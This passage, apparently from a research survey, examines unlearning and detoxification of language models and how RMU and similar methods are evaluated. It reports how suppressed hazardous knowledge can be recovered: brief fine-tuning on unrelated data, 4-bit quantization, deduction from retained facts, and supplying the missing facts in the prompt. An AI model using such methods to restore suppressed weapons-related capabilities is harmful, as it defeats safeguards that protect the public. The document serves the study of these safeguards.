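The distilled text was also not meaningfully less toxic than the plain text. Their average Detoxify scores were 0.003 and 0.008, both negligible. However, a classifier of political leaning labeled 30 percent of the distilled text as right-leaning, compared with 23 percent of the plain text. The direction the models share may therefore include more than toxicity.

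### Detoxifying one answer at a time

A newer method leaves the model alone and adjusts its input. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, start from the prompt's embeddings, X, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer. Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the text that the model writes in response. The program adds random noise Uᵢ to the embeddings N times, scores a new continuation each time, and calculates

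g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the noise. This estimates which way to move the embeddings to make the continuation more toxic. The program takes a small step the other way and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5, which took about three rounds on average with GPT-2 large. The changes are so small that the adjusted embeddings still correspond to the original words.

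With GPT-2 large and the same 1,199 difficult prompts, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 63.9 percent to 0.3 percent. With DeStein, the share was 6.2 percent. Perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5, compared with 8.7 for DeStein.

The 0.3 percent figure is partly a result of how the method was tested, because the program adjusts the prompt until Perspective scores the answer below 0.5, and Perspective then judges the result by the same threshold. DeStein's average highest toxicity score was slightly better (0.116 against 0.156). When Saglam and Kalogerias graded the output with Detoxify instead, their method still produced less toxic text than the alternatives at similar perplexity, so the improvement is not due only to the choice of scorer.

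Nothing in the model has changed, of course. Anyone who runs it without the extra program gets the original behaviour.

### How RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the WMDP benchmark. Their first version was close to steering, in that it pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. They then found that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked by making the activations larger. The revised method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction.

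1. Collect a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set was the research papers behind the benchmark's questions. The retain set was general Wikipedia text.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model, and draw one random vector u of length 1.
3. Choose a fairly early layer. It was the seventh in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters.
4. Run forget-set text through the model. If h(t) is the chosen layer's activation for token t, the forget loss is the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where c is a constant. It is small when every token has almost the same activation, c·u.
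5. Run retain-set text through both models. If h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activation, the retain loss is the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖². It is small when the activations have stayed where they were.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, but only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

For Zephyr-7B, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200, and training took at most a few hundred batches of text.

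When the treated model meets hazardous text, its later layers receive nearly the same meaningless input whatever the text says. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) puts this in mathematical terms. If Z stands for the model's final-layer activations on the forget set and X for the tokens that come next, then

dependence(Z, X) ≤ K × forget loss

where K depends on the size of the activations and on how often the commonest token occurs, and the forget loss applies to the final layer. As the loss approaches zero, the activations carry no information about the next token, so the model cannot predict it. This is a statement about activations on a particular kind of text. It doesn't imply that the parameters have lost anything.

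The treated model also has to detect hazardous text to process it differently. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares RMU to a switch that is very sensitive to keywords, because once a hazardous concept appears, the model's activations are distorted for the rest of the prompt.

#### Scores on the benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to three open models.

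| Model | Biology before and after | Cybersecurity before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

In biology, RMU removed between 82 and 89 percent of each model's accuracy above chance. Average MMLU accuracy fell by only one or two points, but the losses in virology and computer security were larger. Of the three earlier unlearning methods that Li, Pan and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, the most effective in biology lowered accuracy only to 43.8 percent, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

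RMU looks better on these scores than the pretraining filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested on other models, but its effect was far less durable.

RMU is still widely used, and later work has mostly refined how it moves the activations. The constant c needs separate tuning for each model (it was 300 for Yi-34B). AdapRMU, a variant described in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), sets the constant from the size of the model's activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU's random push as unselective and instead concentrates it on the dimensions that matter most for the forget set.

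### Evidence that the knowledge is still in the model

Li, Pan and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to pick the right answer from the treated model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. But RMU corrupts the activations from an early layer onwards. If later layers still store the facts but no longer receive usable input, their activations will not reveal those facts.

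The same paper acknowledges that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. It also reports that fine-tuning a treated 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. The knowledge may have survived the treatment, or the model may have learned it again from the forget set.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They divided the target facts into two groups so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If unlearning had removed the second group, training on the first could not bring it back.

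For facts that the models had learned in pretraining, this procedure recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy with every method tested, including RMU, gradient ascent and training on incorrect facts. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because accuracy includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that originally scored 60 percent would return to at least 53 percent, regaining about 80 percent of its lead over the 25 percent expected from guessing. That is still far too much to explain unless most of the knowledge had stayed in the parameters.

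Deeb and Roger also applied unlearning to facts they had added by fine-tuning, as some evaluations do for convenience. Those facts were harder to recover. Such a test can therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, which is what a developer usually wants to remove.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on just 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, and neither could the Wikipedia articles that undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

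A better training objective seems unlikely to solve the problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tested what should be the best possible objective, training a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. The trained model came to behave like the one it imitated, but a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge, so matching outputs had not been enough to remove it.

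Lee and colleagues had more success when they trained a new, randomly initialised model on the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learned the behaviour without the hidden knowledge, because it had no old parameters that could retain it. This method is much closer to filtering than to suppression, and it takes much of the compute of a second training run.

### Losing the suppression by compressing the model

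People often compress a model so that it fits on a cheaper computer. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values, such as 16 when each parameter is stored in 4 bits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a model by quantization can undo unlearning. They tested methods that try to remove particular knowledge while preserving a model's general abilities. On average, the treated models kept 21 percent of the target knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit compression.

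This happens because a method designed to preserve general abilities changes each parameter very little. Suppose that compression rounds each parameter to the nearest 0.01 and that unlearning moves one from 0.0231 to 0.0244. Both round to 0.02, so compression erases the change. If most changes are erased this way, the compressed model is nearly the same as the model before unlearning.

The target knowledge in these tests came from news articles and books, and the result may be different when RMU is used to remove biology knowledge. RMU moves activations a long way, which might require parameter changes large enough to survive rounding. Preference training against toxicity seems more likely to be undone by rounding, since Lee, Bai and colleagues found that such training barely changed any parameter, but they did not test compression.

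A developer who releases a suppressed model should expect some people to undo the suppression by accident when they compress the model. The developer should therefore test the compressed versions that people are likely to use.

### Accidental insults and determined users

Suppression leaves both toxicity and hazardous knowledge in the model, though the evidence for each is different. Researchers found neurons that still produced insults when made more active. For hazardous knowledge, they showed that suppressed facts returned after further training that could not have taught them.

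For toxicity, it often doesn't matter that the suppressed behavior can be restored. Ordinary users will not rescale a model's neurons, so a model that stays polite in ordinary use protects them just as well as one with no capacity for abuse. Someone who does restore the behavior gains little, because anyone can write an insult.

Someone who restores a model's hazardous knowledge may gain something they could not have produced alone. If the model's parameters are public, one person can undo the suppression and distribute the restored model to people with no technical skill.

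Suppression is more useful when a company keeps the parameters on its own servers. Adversarial prompts can still sometimes elicit what a developer has suppressed, but users cannot edit or compress the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU with this case in mind, and note that the company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before making the model available. If the customer's training comes last, even ten harmless examples might be enough to restore the knowledge.

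## Checking what the model can work out from what remains

Even if a developer has removed a fact so thoroughly that neither clever prompts nor further training on other subjects will bring it back, a user may still be able to get it from the model in three ways.

- Deduction: the fact follows from other facts that the model still has.
- Recombination: the model reaches a harmful result by joining harmless facts and skills, none of which implies it.
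- Supplied information: the user pastes in the missing text, or the model finds it with a search tool.

A developer can list the facts that a simple deduction depends on, but nobody can list every useful combination of what a model has learned. Changing a model's parameters also can't control what its users type.

### When a fact follows from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave a precise definition for deduction. Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, and R a set of rules that connect them. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it when someone applies the rules as often as possible. A method that tries to remove a target fact k will remove some set of facts U, which leaves K \ U. It has achieved "deep unlearning" if

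k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

so that k neither remains in the model nor follows from what remains. If k is gone but still follows, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

A small family shows how this works. The target is "Anna's child is Ben", and the model also knows four other facts:

1. Anna's husband is Carl.
2. Ben's father is Carl.
3. Dora's mother is Anna.
4. Ben's sister is Dora.

Two rules connect them. If a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers, and if a woman is the mother of a child's sister, the child is also hers. (Both rules ignore stepfamilies, as do those that Wu and colleagues use.) Facts 1 and 2 together imply the target, and so do facts 3 and 4, so the model can still derive the target if the developer deletes only that. To prevent this, the developer must also delete fact 1 or 2, and fact 3 or 4. The model then loses two harmless facts along with the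 target and keeps two of the original five.

Choosing which facts to delete gets harder when the model knows more. Suppose it also knows that Dora's father is Carl (fact 5), and that a brother and sister have the same father. Deleting facts 2 and 3 no longer works, because the model can infer fact 2 from facts 4 and 5, then combine it with fact 1 to get the target. Deleting facts 2 and 4 still works. Deleting facts 2, 3 and 5 also works, but it removes one more harmless fact.

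Wu and colleagues call a removal set minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. The set with facts 2, 3 and 5 is minimal, even though another set is smaller. For more than half of the facts in their much larger family, a computer search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Removing a single fact sometimes meant removing more than 10.

### The cost of breaking every derivation

That family had 100 fictitious members, with 400 facts about relationships, 300 about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on these facts, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They scored each attempt on two measures:

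recall = |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

accuracy = the share of facts outside U\* that the model kept

where U\* is the minimal set that the method came closest to removing completely.

No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 percent of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Removing one fact therefore meant losing about 160 of the other 700. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the loss came from removing the facts that implied it. Facts about other family relationships were damaged more than facts about jobs and birthplaces.

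A recall of 0.8 does not guarantee success either. If a method removes only part of a minimal set, the target still follows from the remaining facts, unless the method also happened to delete another fact needed to derive it. The results may also be optimistic because Wu and colleagues added the family to the models by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts added this way are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining.

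#### Uncertain inferences about real facts

Most real inferences are less certain than those about the family. Suppose a developer has deleted facts 1 and 4. No strict rule now leads to the target, but Ben and Dora have the same father and Dora's mother is Anna, so Anna is probably Ben's mother too.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, allowed for such guesses. They took 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a public database built partly from Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods. They then collected the related facts that the model still accepted, up to three steps away from the target, and asked a second language model to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly these supported the target. If f(G) is the rating before unlearning and f(G′) the rating afterwards, the score for each target is

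[f(G) − f(G′)] / f(G)

which is 1 if nobody can infer the target any more and 0 if unlearning made no difference.

In most cases the average score was at least 20 percent lower than the score from asking about the target alone, and in more than half it was over 30 percent lower. One model no longer confidently recalled that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained the facts that the firm was connected with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. Those facts don't prove that the firm created the building, but the second model inferred it from them, and a correct guess is enough for an attacker.

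Three doctoral students rated 50 of the cases to check the second model, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's. Where they disagreed with the model, the students had often missed a connection among 50 to 100 related facts, so manual review is not a safe substitute for the model.

#### Choosing the cheapest facts to remove

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to limit the loss of innocent facts. Their program searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It then selects the set of facts C that breaks every chain it has found at the lowest total cost,

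Σ c(t), over all facts t in C

where c(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The program therefore prefers to delete a few facts that the model was unsure of anyway. Computer scientists call this a minimum cut.

They tested it on 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. The table shows results for one unlearning method on two recent models. The first figure in each pair measures how far the method weakened the chains of supporting facts, where 1 is complete success. The second is the share of questions about other nearby facts that the model answered as before.

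| Facts selected for removal | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39, 93% | 0.56, 95% |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 1.00, 20% | 0.95, 61% |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.58, 84% | 0.88, 89% |

Removing every supporting fact badly damaged Gemma. With two of the other four methods, its scores on nearby facts and on a general reasoning test fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage in both models, but it left many of the chains usable in Gemma.

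The minimum cut also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 200 with Qwen, average success fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because their search missed more of the chains leading to the additional targets. A developer who wants to remove a technical subject may have thousands of targets.

#### From families to science

Nobody has a complete list of the facts and rules of virology, so a developer cannot calculate a minimal removal set for it. Even with a complete list, finding the best set can take an impractical amount of computing, and Wu and colleagues had to use an approximation even for 700 facts. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found that current unlearning methods often suppressed scientific claims only superficially, and attributes part of the difficulty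 to the connections between claims.

WMDP, the usual test for hazardous knowledge, does not measure whether a model can work out removed knowledge from what remains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks without questions that require several steps of inference. A model could score at chance on WMDP and still have the premises from which someone could work out the answers.

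Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and information that was meant to be removed can appear there too. According to *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), RMU removed the final answer from such a model, but the written reasoning still contained cues to the correct option. Grading only the final answer would miss these cues. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the information from both the reasoning and the answer.

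### Facts that no training document states

Filtering the training text does not always avoid the problem of hidden premises. A model can sometimes infer a fact during training from documents that only hint at it, even when the documents that state it have been removed.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed this with cities in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city about its distance and direction from other cities. Those other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. No single statement identified a city. They repeated the experiment with 10 copies of the model.

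When asked which city "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between the local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57 percent of their probability on the right one. An ordinary GPT-3.5 did not identify the cities when given up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt, so the models had probably identified them during training.

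Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition if it was simple, such as x + 14. Models trained on examples that each showed one coin flip could tell a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that does so 70 percent of the time, which requires combining evidence from at least 122 flips. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

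Treutlein and colleagues chose these tasks to see whether such inference was possible at all. They found it unreliable, especially with complicated patterns, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way. Their training sets also contained thousands of clues to each answer and almost nothing else. After filtering, only a few clues to a specialised laboratory method might remain, scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, so a result from 2024 is weak evidence of what larger models can infer now.

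A developer can test whether a filtered model has worked out missing knowledge from what remains. If the model does better on questions about the missing subject than its knowledge of neighbouring subjects would predict, it may have inferred some of the answers. The developer would first have to rule out that the filter had missed documents on the subject.

### Putting harmless facts and skills together

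A deduction starts from facts that settle the answer. Recombination is more like research, because someone has to find the right pieces, guess how they fit together and test the result. Barez and colleagues think that this makes removal much harder. Their argument has three steps:

1. A piece of knowledge can sit in a fairly small part of a model, but a capability arises when many pieces work together, often from different fields.
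2. Most of those pieces have ordinary uses, so a developer will want to keep them.
3. A model that keeps the pieces may put them together again, even after the developer has removed every direct description of the harmful result.

They add that the danger of some knowledge depends on who uses it and for what. Removal therefore gets harder in stages, from single training examples, to facts stated in many documents, to facts with both good and bad uses, and finally to abilities that cannot be traced to any particular text.

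Experiments support parts of this argument. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on a wide range of documents when they solve simple mathematical problems, which fits the first step. Marosi and Antal's chess models could choose good replies to check without training on such positions, which fits the third step. But nobody has publicly shown a model rebuilding a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge after a developer had removed it. Barez and colleagues show that current tests could miss such a recovery, but they don't show how likely it is.

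#### Reinventing an algorithm

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes the closest experiment, which concerns computer science, but does not run it. To test whether models can make discoveries, the paper suggests removing a known result from a model, along with every intermediate result and chain of reasoning that leads to it, and then checking whether the model can derive the result again from basic principles.

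Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran a less strict version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They chose 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained three models to answer questions about each algorithm without revealing it, but left related knowledge alone. They then gave the models programming problems that required the missing algorithm. The models could run code, and a copy of the same model criticised their failed attempts. For each algorithm, a model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a description of the steps. An attempt succeeded if the program passed a set of tests within a time limit.

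The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the number of algorithms that each model recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Steps described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, answers directly | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3 4B, reasons first | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasons first | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

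Without a hint, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the simpler ones. Gemma found Dijkstra's algorithm in 88 percent of its attempts. A programming website had rated most of the algorithms for difficulty, and none of the models found any of the six it rated hardest. They also failed to find Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices.

Some of the successes may be recall rather than reinvention, since unlearning tends to leave knowledge in the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent. They also found that untreated models did much worse when the program merely stopped them from writing words related to an algorithm's name, which suggests that they normally rely heavily on recall.

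The failures are also hard to interpret as evidence about removal in general. These models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and a larger one might have found the difficult algorithms too. But the models had a precisely defined kind of solution to look for and a program that checked within seconds whether they had found it. Someone trying to recover a laboratory method would have neither advantage.

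#### Two older versions of the problem

People combined published facts to find new ones long before language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go numb and white in the cold, tend to have thick blood and narrowed vessels. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood and relaxes the vessels. Neither set cited the other, and no paper suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. Swanson proposed the treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

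A filter that searched those papers for the finished idea would have removed nothing, because nobody had yet written it down. Recombination can also take a lot of work. Swanson had to choose two promising subjects from a huge number of possible pairs, read the papers and recognise the link, and it still took a trial with patients to find out whether he was right.

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, United States officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a sensitive connection that the separate facts do not. A language model resembles a very large compilation, so the rule supports the view that harmless text can add up to something hazardous. But the rule restricts access to the compilation and leaves the individual facts in circulation. The equivalent for a model would be to limit access to the model itself, much as Li, Pan and colleagues did when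 they suggested a separate version for approved users.

### Information from the prompt or a search

Users can also simply give a model what it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that language models can learn a new task or concept from a description in the prompt. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ a set of questions about the missing subject, then with a suitable prompt

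M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

They illustrate this with animals. A model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, having stripes and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, a user can restore it by telling the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

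The argument applies even to a model that was never trained on text about tigers, so better unlearning would not help. Shumailov and colleagues, who report no experiment, conclude that developers also need to filter what users send and what the model returns, though they expect these filters to be imperfect.

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 open-book questions on dual-use biology. The models did well when the prompt included the relevant passage. A model with a search tool could presumably find such passages itself, so they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

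When a passage answers a short factual question in plain words, a model that repeats the answer adds very little, because a person could read the same passage. The real failure in that case was that the passage was available. The model can add more when the passage is long, highly technical or in a language the user cannot read, because it can explain the passage, connect it with other material and apply it to the user's own situation. A model with search can help further, since a user who finds the passage alone must already know roughly what to look for. Answering questions about a passage does not show how well a filtered model would do any of these harder tasks.

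A useful measure is therefore how much information a user has to supply. In the tiger example, it is one sentence. If a model has lost a whole body of facts and cannot derive them, the prompt must contain those facts, just as the shortest program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition must contain whatever the model lacks. The hints in the algorithm experiment roughly measure this. A general hint helped a little, but the two reasoning models recovered all 20 algorithms only when the hints described the steps, and a user who could write those hints would already know the answer.

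A company also has more control over the information supplied to a model than over what the model deduces. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can block certain search results or stop a conversation that contains hazardous documents. It can do neither once anyone can download the parameters.

### Whether toxicity comes back in the same way

Insults consist of ordinary words too. A word filter would not catch "You have the brains of a turnip", and a model that has never seen the phrase could easily compose it. A user could also invent a slur and define it in the prompt, as in the tiger example. By this reasoning, toxicity and hazardous knowledge differ only in degree, because a model can rebuild either from harmless parts.

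The difference in degree is very large, though. Composing an insult takes one step, almost any attempt will do, and the user can see at once whether it worked. A technical procedure may have many steps that all need to be right. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it will complete a 10-step procedure correctly about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a 20-step procedure about 12 percent. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only show how quickly the chance of success can fall.

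### How much effort a derivation takes

A model can know every fact needed for a short derivation and still fail to draw the conclusion. *Omanic* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining several facts. When models knew all the individual facts and were asked to answer directly, they got only about 60 percent of the questions right. Writing out the reasoning usually helps, so this figure is probably too low for a model that does so routinely.

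Checking answers may be a bigger obstacle than reasoning. Gemma found Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of links joining all the points in a network, in 3 percent of its unaided attempts, or about 4 out of 128. Automatic tests identified those four. Without such tests, a user would have had no easy way to tell which of the 128 programs worked. In biology, a test may require a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, as well as practical skill that a model cannot learn from text.

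So removal can be worth doing even if a determined expert could undo it. An expert probably has other sources, while a novice who once needed to ask a single question would now need to find the premises, direct the reasoning and recognise a correct answer. Critics of unlearning are sometimes too strict in treating any possible derivation as a complete failure. That standard would be reasonable for keeping a secret, but this safeguard is meant to make the knowledge harder to obtain.

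The effort needed to work out removed knowledge will fall as models improve, however. A better model makes fewer mistakes per step and can check more of its own work. Raising the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 12 to 82 percent. One person who succeeds can also publish the result, so nobody else has to derive it. A developer who finds that a model cannot recover some removed knowledge should therefore repeat the test whenever the model gains better reasoning, a search tool or a way to run experiments.

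Nobody seems to have measured how much harder it is to solve practical problems with a model after a scientific subject has been removed. Researchers could measure this safely by filtering a harmless speciality out of a model's training text, asking novices to solve practical problems with the filtered model and with an unfiltered one, and comparing how long they take and how often they succeed.

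## Measuring success: scoring outputs and testing capability

Researchers who detoxified models checked whether it had worked by sampling the models' output and scoring it for toxicity. With hazardous knowledge, a model can look safe on this kind of test even though a determined user could still extract the knowledge. After filtering a model's training text or suppressing a subject in a finished model, a developer therefore also needs to test what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw the knowledge out.

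### A failure rate of 1 percent

Each insult does separate harm, so halving the rate of toxic texts halves the harm, but someone looking for hazardous knowledge may need only one good answer. If each try has an independent chance q of producing it, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for toxic continuations. If q is 1 percent, the chance of success within 300 tries is about 95 percent. Halving q to 0.5 percent lowers this only to about 78 percent, and a user can get back to 95 percent by trying 600 times.

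The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from sampling. Suppose 300 sampled answers are all harmless. A model with a true harmful rate of 1 percent would produce this result about 5 percent of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would require about 30,000 sampled answers, all harmless.

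An average also hides how bad the worst answer is. On a scale from 0 to 1, 99 refusals that score 0 and one complete protocol that scores 1 have the same average as 100 vague answers that score 0.01 each.

### When repeated tries help less

The 95 percent figure assumes that the tries are independent. If one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average rate is still 1 percent, but a user who picks one prompt and repeats it 300 times has only a 1 percent chance of success. To reach 95 percent, the user has to try 300 different prompts. A user who learns from each failure may do better.

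A model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, as SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, uses 542 expert-written prompts to test whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent. A refusal rate measured at launch can therefore go out of date.

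Repetition also helps little if the model lacks the fact. On a question with four plausible answers, someone who asks often enough will see all four and still not know which is right. Taking the most common answer works if the model favors the right one. If it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and three wrong ones 20 percent each, the right answer will usually be the most common among 32 responses. But if the model picks at random, the most common answer is no better than a guess, and if it has learned something false, the most common answer will be wrong.

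Finally, the user has to recognise the correct output. A novice with 300 protocols, one of them correct, might have to test them in a laboratory. At a week each, testing all 300 would take almost six years.

Refusal scores, such as SecureBio's, are useful for checking the safeguards on a hosted model, but they can't show that a developer has removed any knowledge. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score even if it still contains full knowledge of the subject, and a model without that knowledge may get a bad score because it answers every question with nonsense instead of refusing.

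### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version of the benchmark had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues first worked out how an attacker might proceed. In biology, the steps were choosing an agent, designing it, building it and testing it. In cybersecurity, they ranged from studying a target to what an attacker does after breaking in. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer during these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

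Because a public test could not contain real instructions for weapons, the questions cover proxy knowledge, such as precursors of the hazardous knowledge, topics close to it, or single components of it. For example, one question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist should know. Li, Pan and colleagues also removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

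They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first claim assumes that a model's proxy knowledge, which the questions test, indicates how much hazardous knowledge it has. That is plausible before unlearning, because a model that knows advanced virology probably learned the easier parts too. It is less plausible after a developer has trained a model specifically to fail these questions, since the model might lose the proxy knowledge and keep some of the hazardous knowledge.

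#### Guessing the answer from the options

Someone who knows no biology can score well above chance on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They also gave three language models only the four answer options, without the question, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed at random.

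O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models in two formats meant to prevent this. The multiple-choice version leaves out the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. The completion version has 1,076 questions and hides the options. It corrects for the length of each answer and leaves out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C".

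| Model | All biology questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | No options shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Same model with the strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67% | 87% | 58% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 89% | 65% | 46% |

Llama scores 72 or 46 percent on WMDP depending on the version of the test, so a score means little unless the developer says how the test was run.

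The guessable questions still measure some knowledge. One asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and three of its four options are false statements that a model with some knowledge of virology can rule out without seeing the question. The unfiltered model beat chance by 48 points on the guessable questions and 18 points on the others, while the filtered model beat it by 24 and 10, so the filter cut the lead by about half in each case. If the guessable questions had tested only test-taking skill, removing biology papers should have made little difference to the scores on them. Leaving out the guessable questions therefore avoids giving models credit for test-taking skill, but it also discards some evidence of real knowledge.

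A model can also score low because it is unfamiliar with the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 practice questions, after removing any that might teach the missing biology. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Even the version without options only compares four prewritten answers, so it can't show whether a model would come up with the right one unaided.

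### Open-ended tasks for experts

A harder test describes a problem and lets the model answer freely. This is more expensive because someone has to grade the answers. Developers report how they tested a model before release in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes an open-ended test on laboratory protocols and two on troubleshooting, one of them in virology.

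Troubleshooting questions are closer to what an attacker would need than isolated facts are, because the model has to work out why an experiment failed. But models now do too well on them for the scores to be reassuring. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Until then, a company could point out that its model knew less than an expert. The tests are still useful for judging a removal by how far the score falls.

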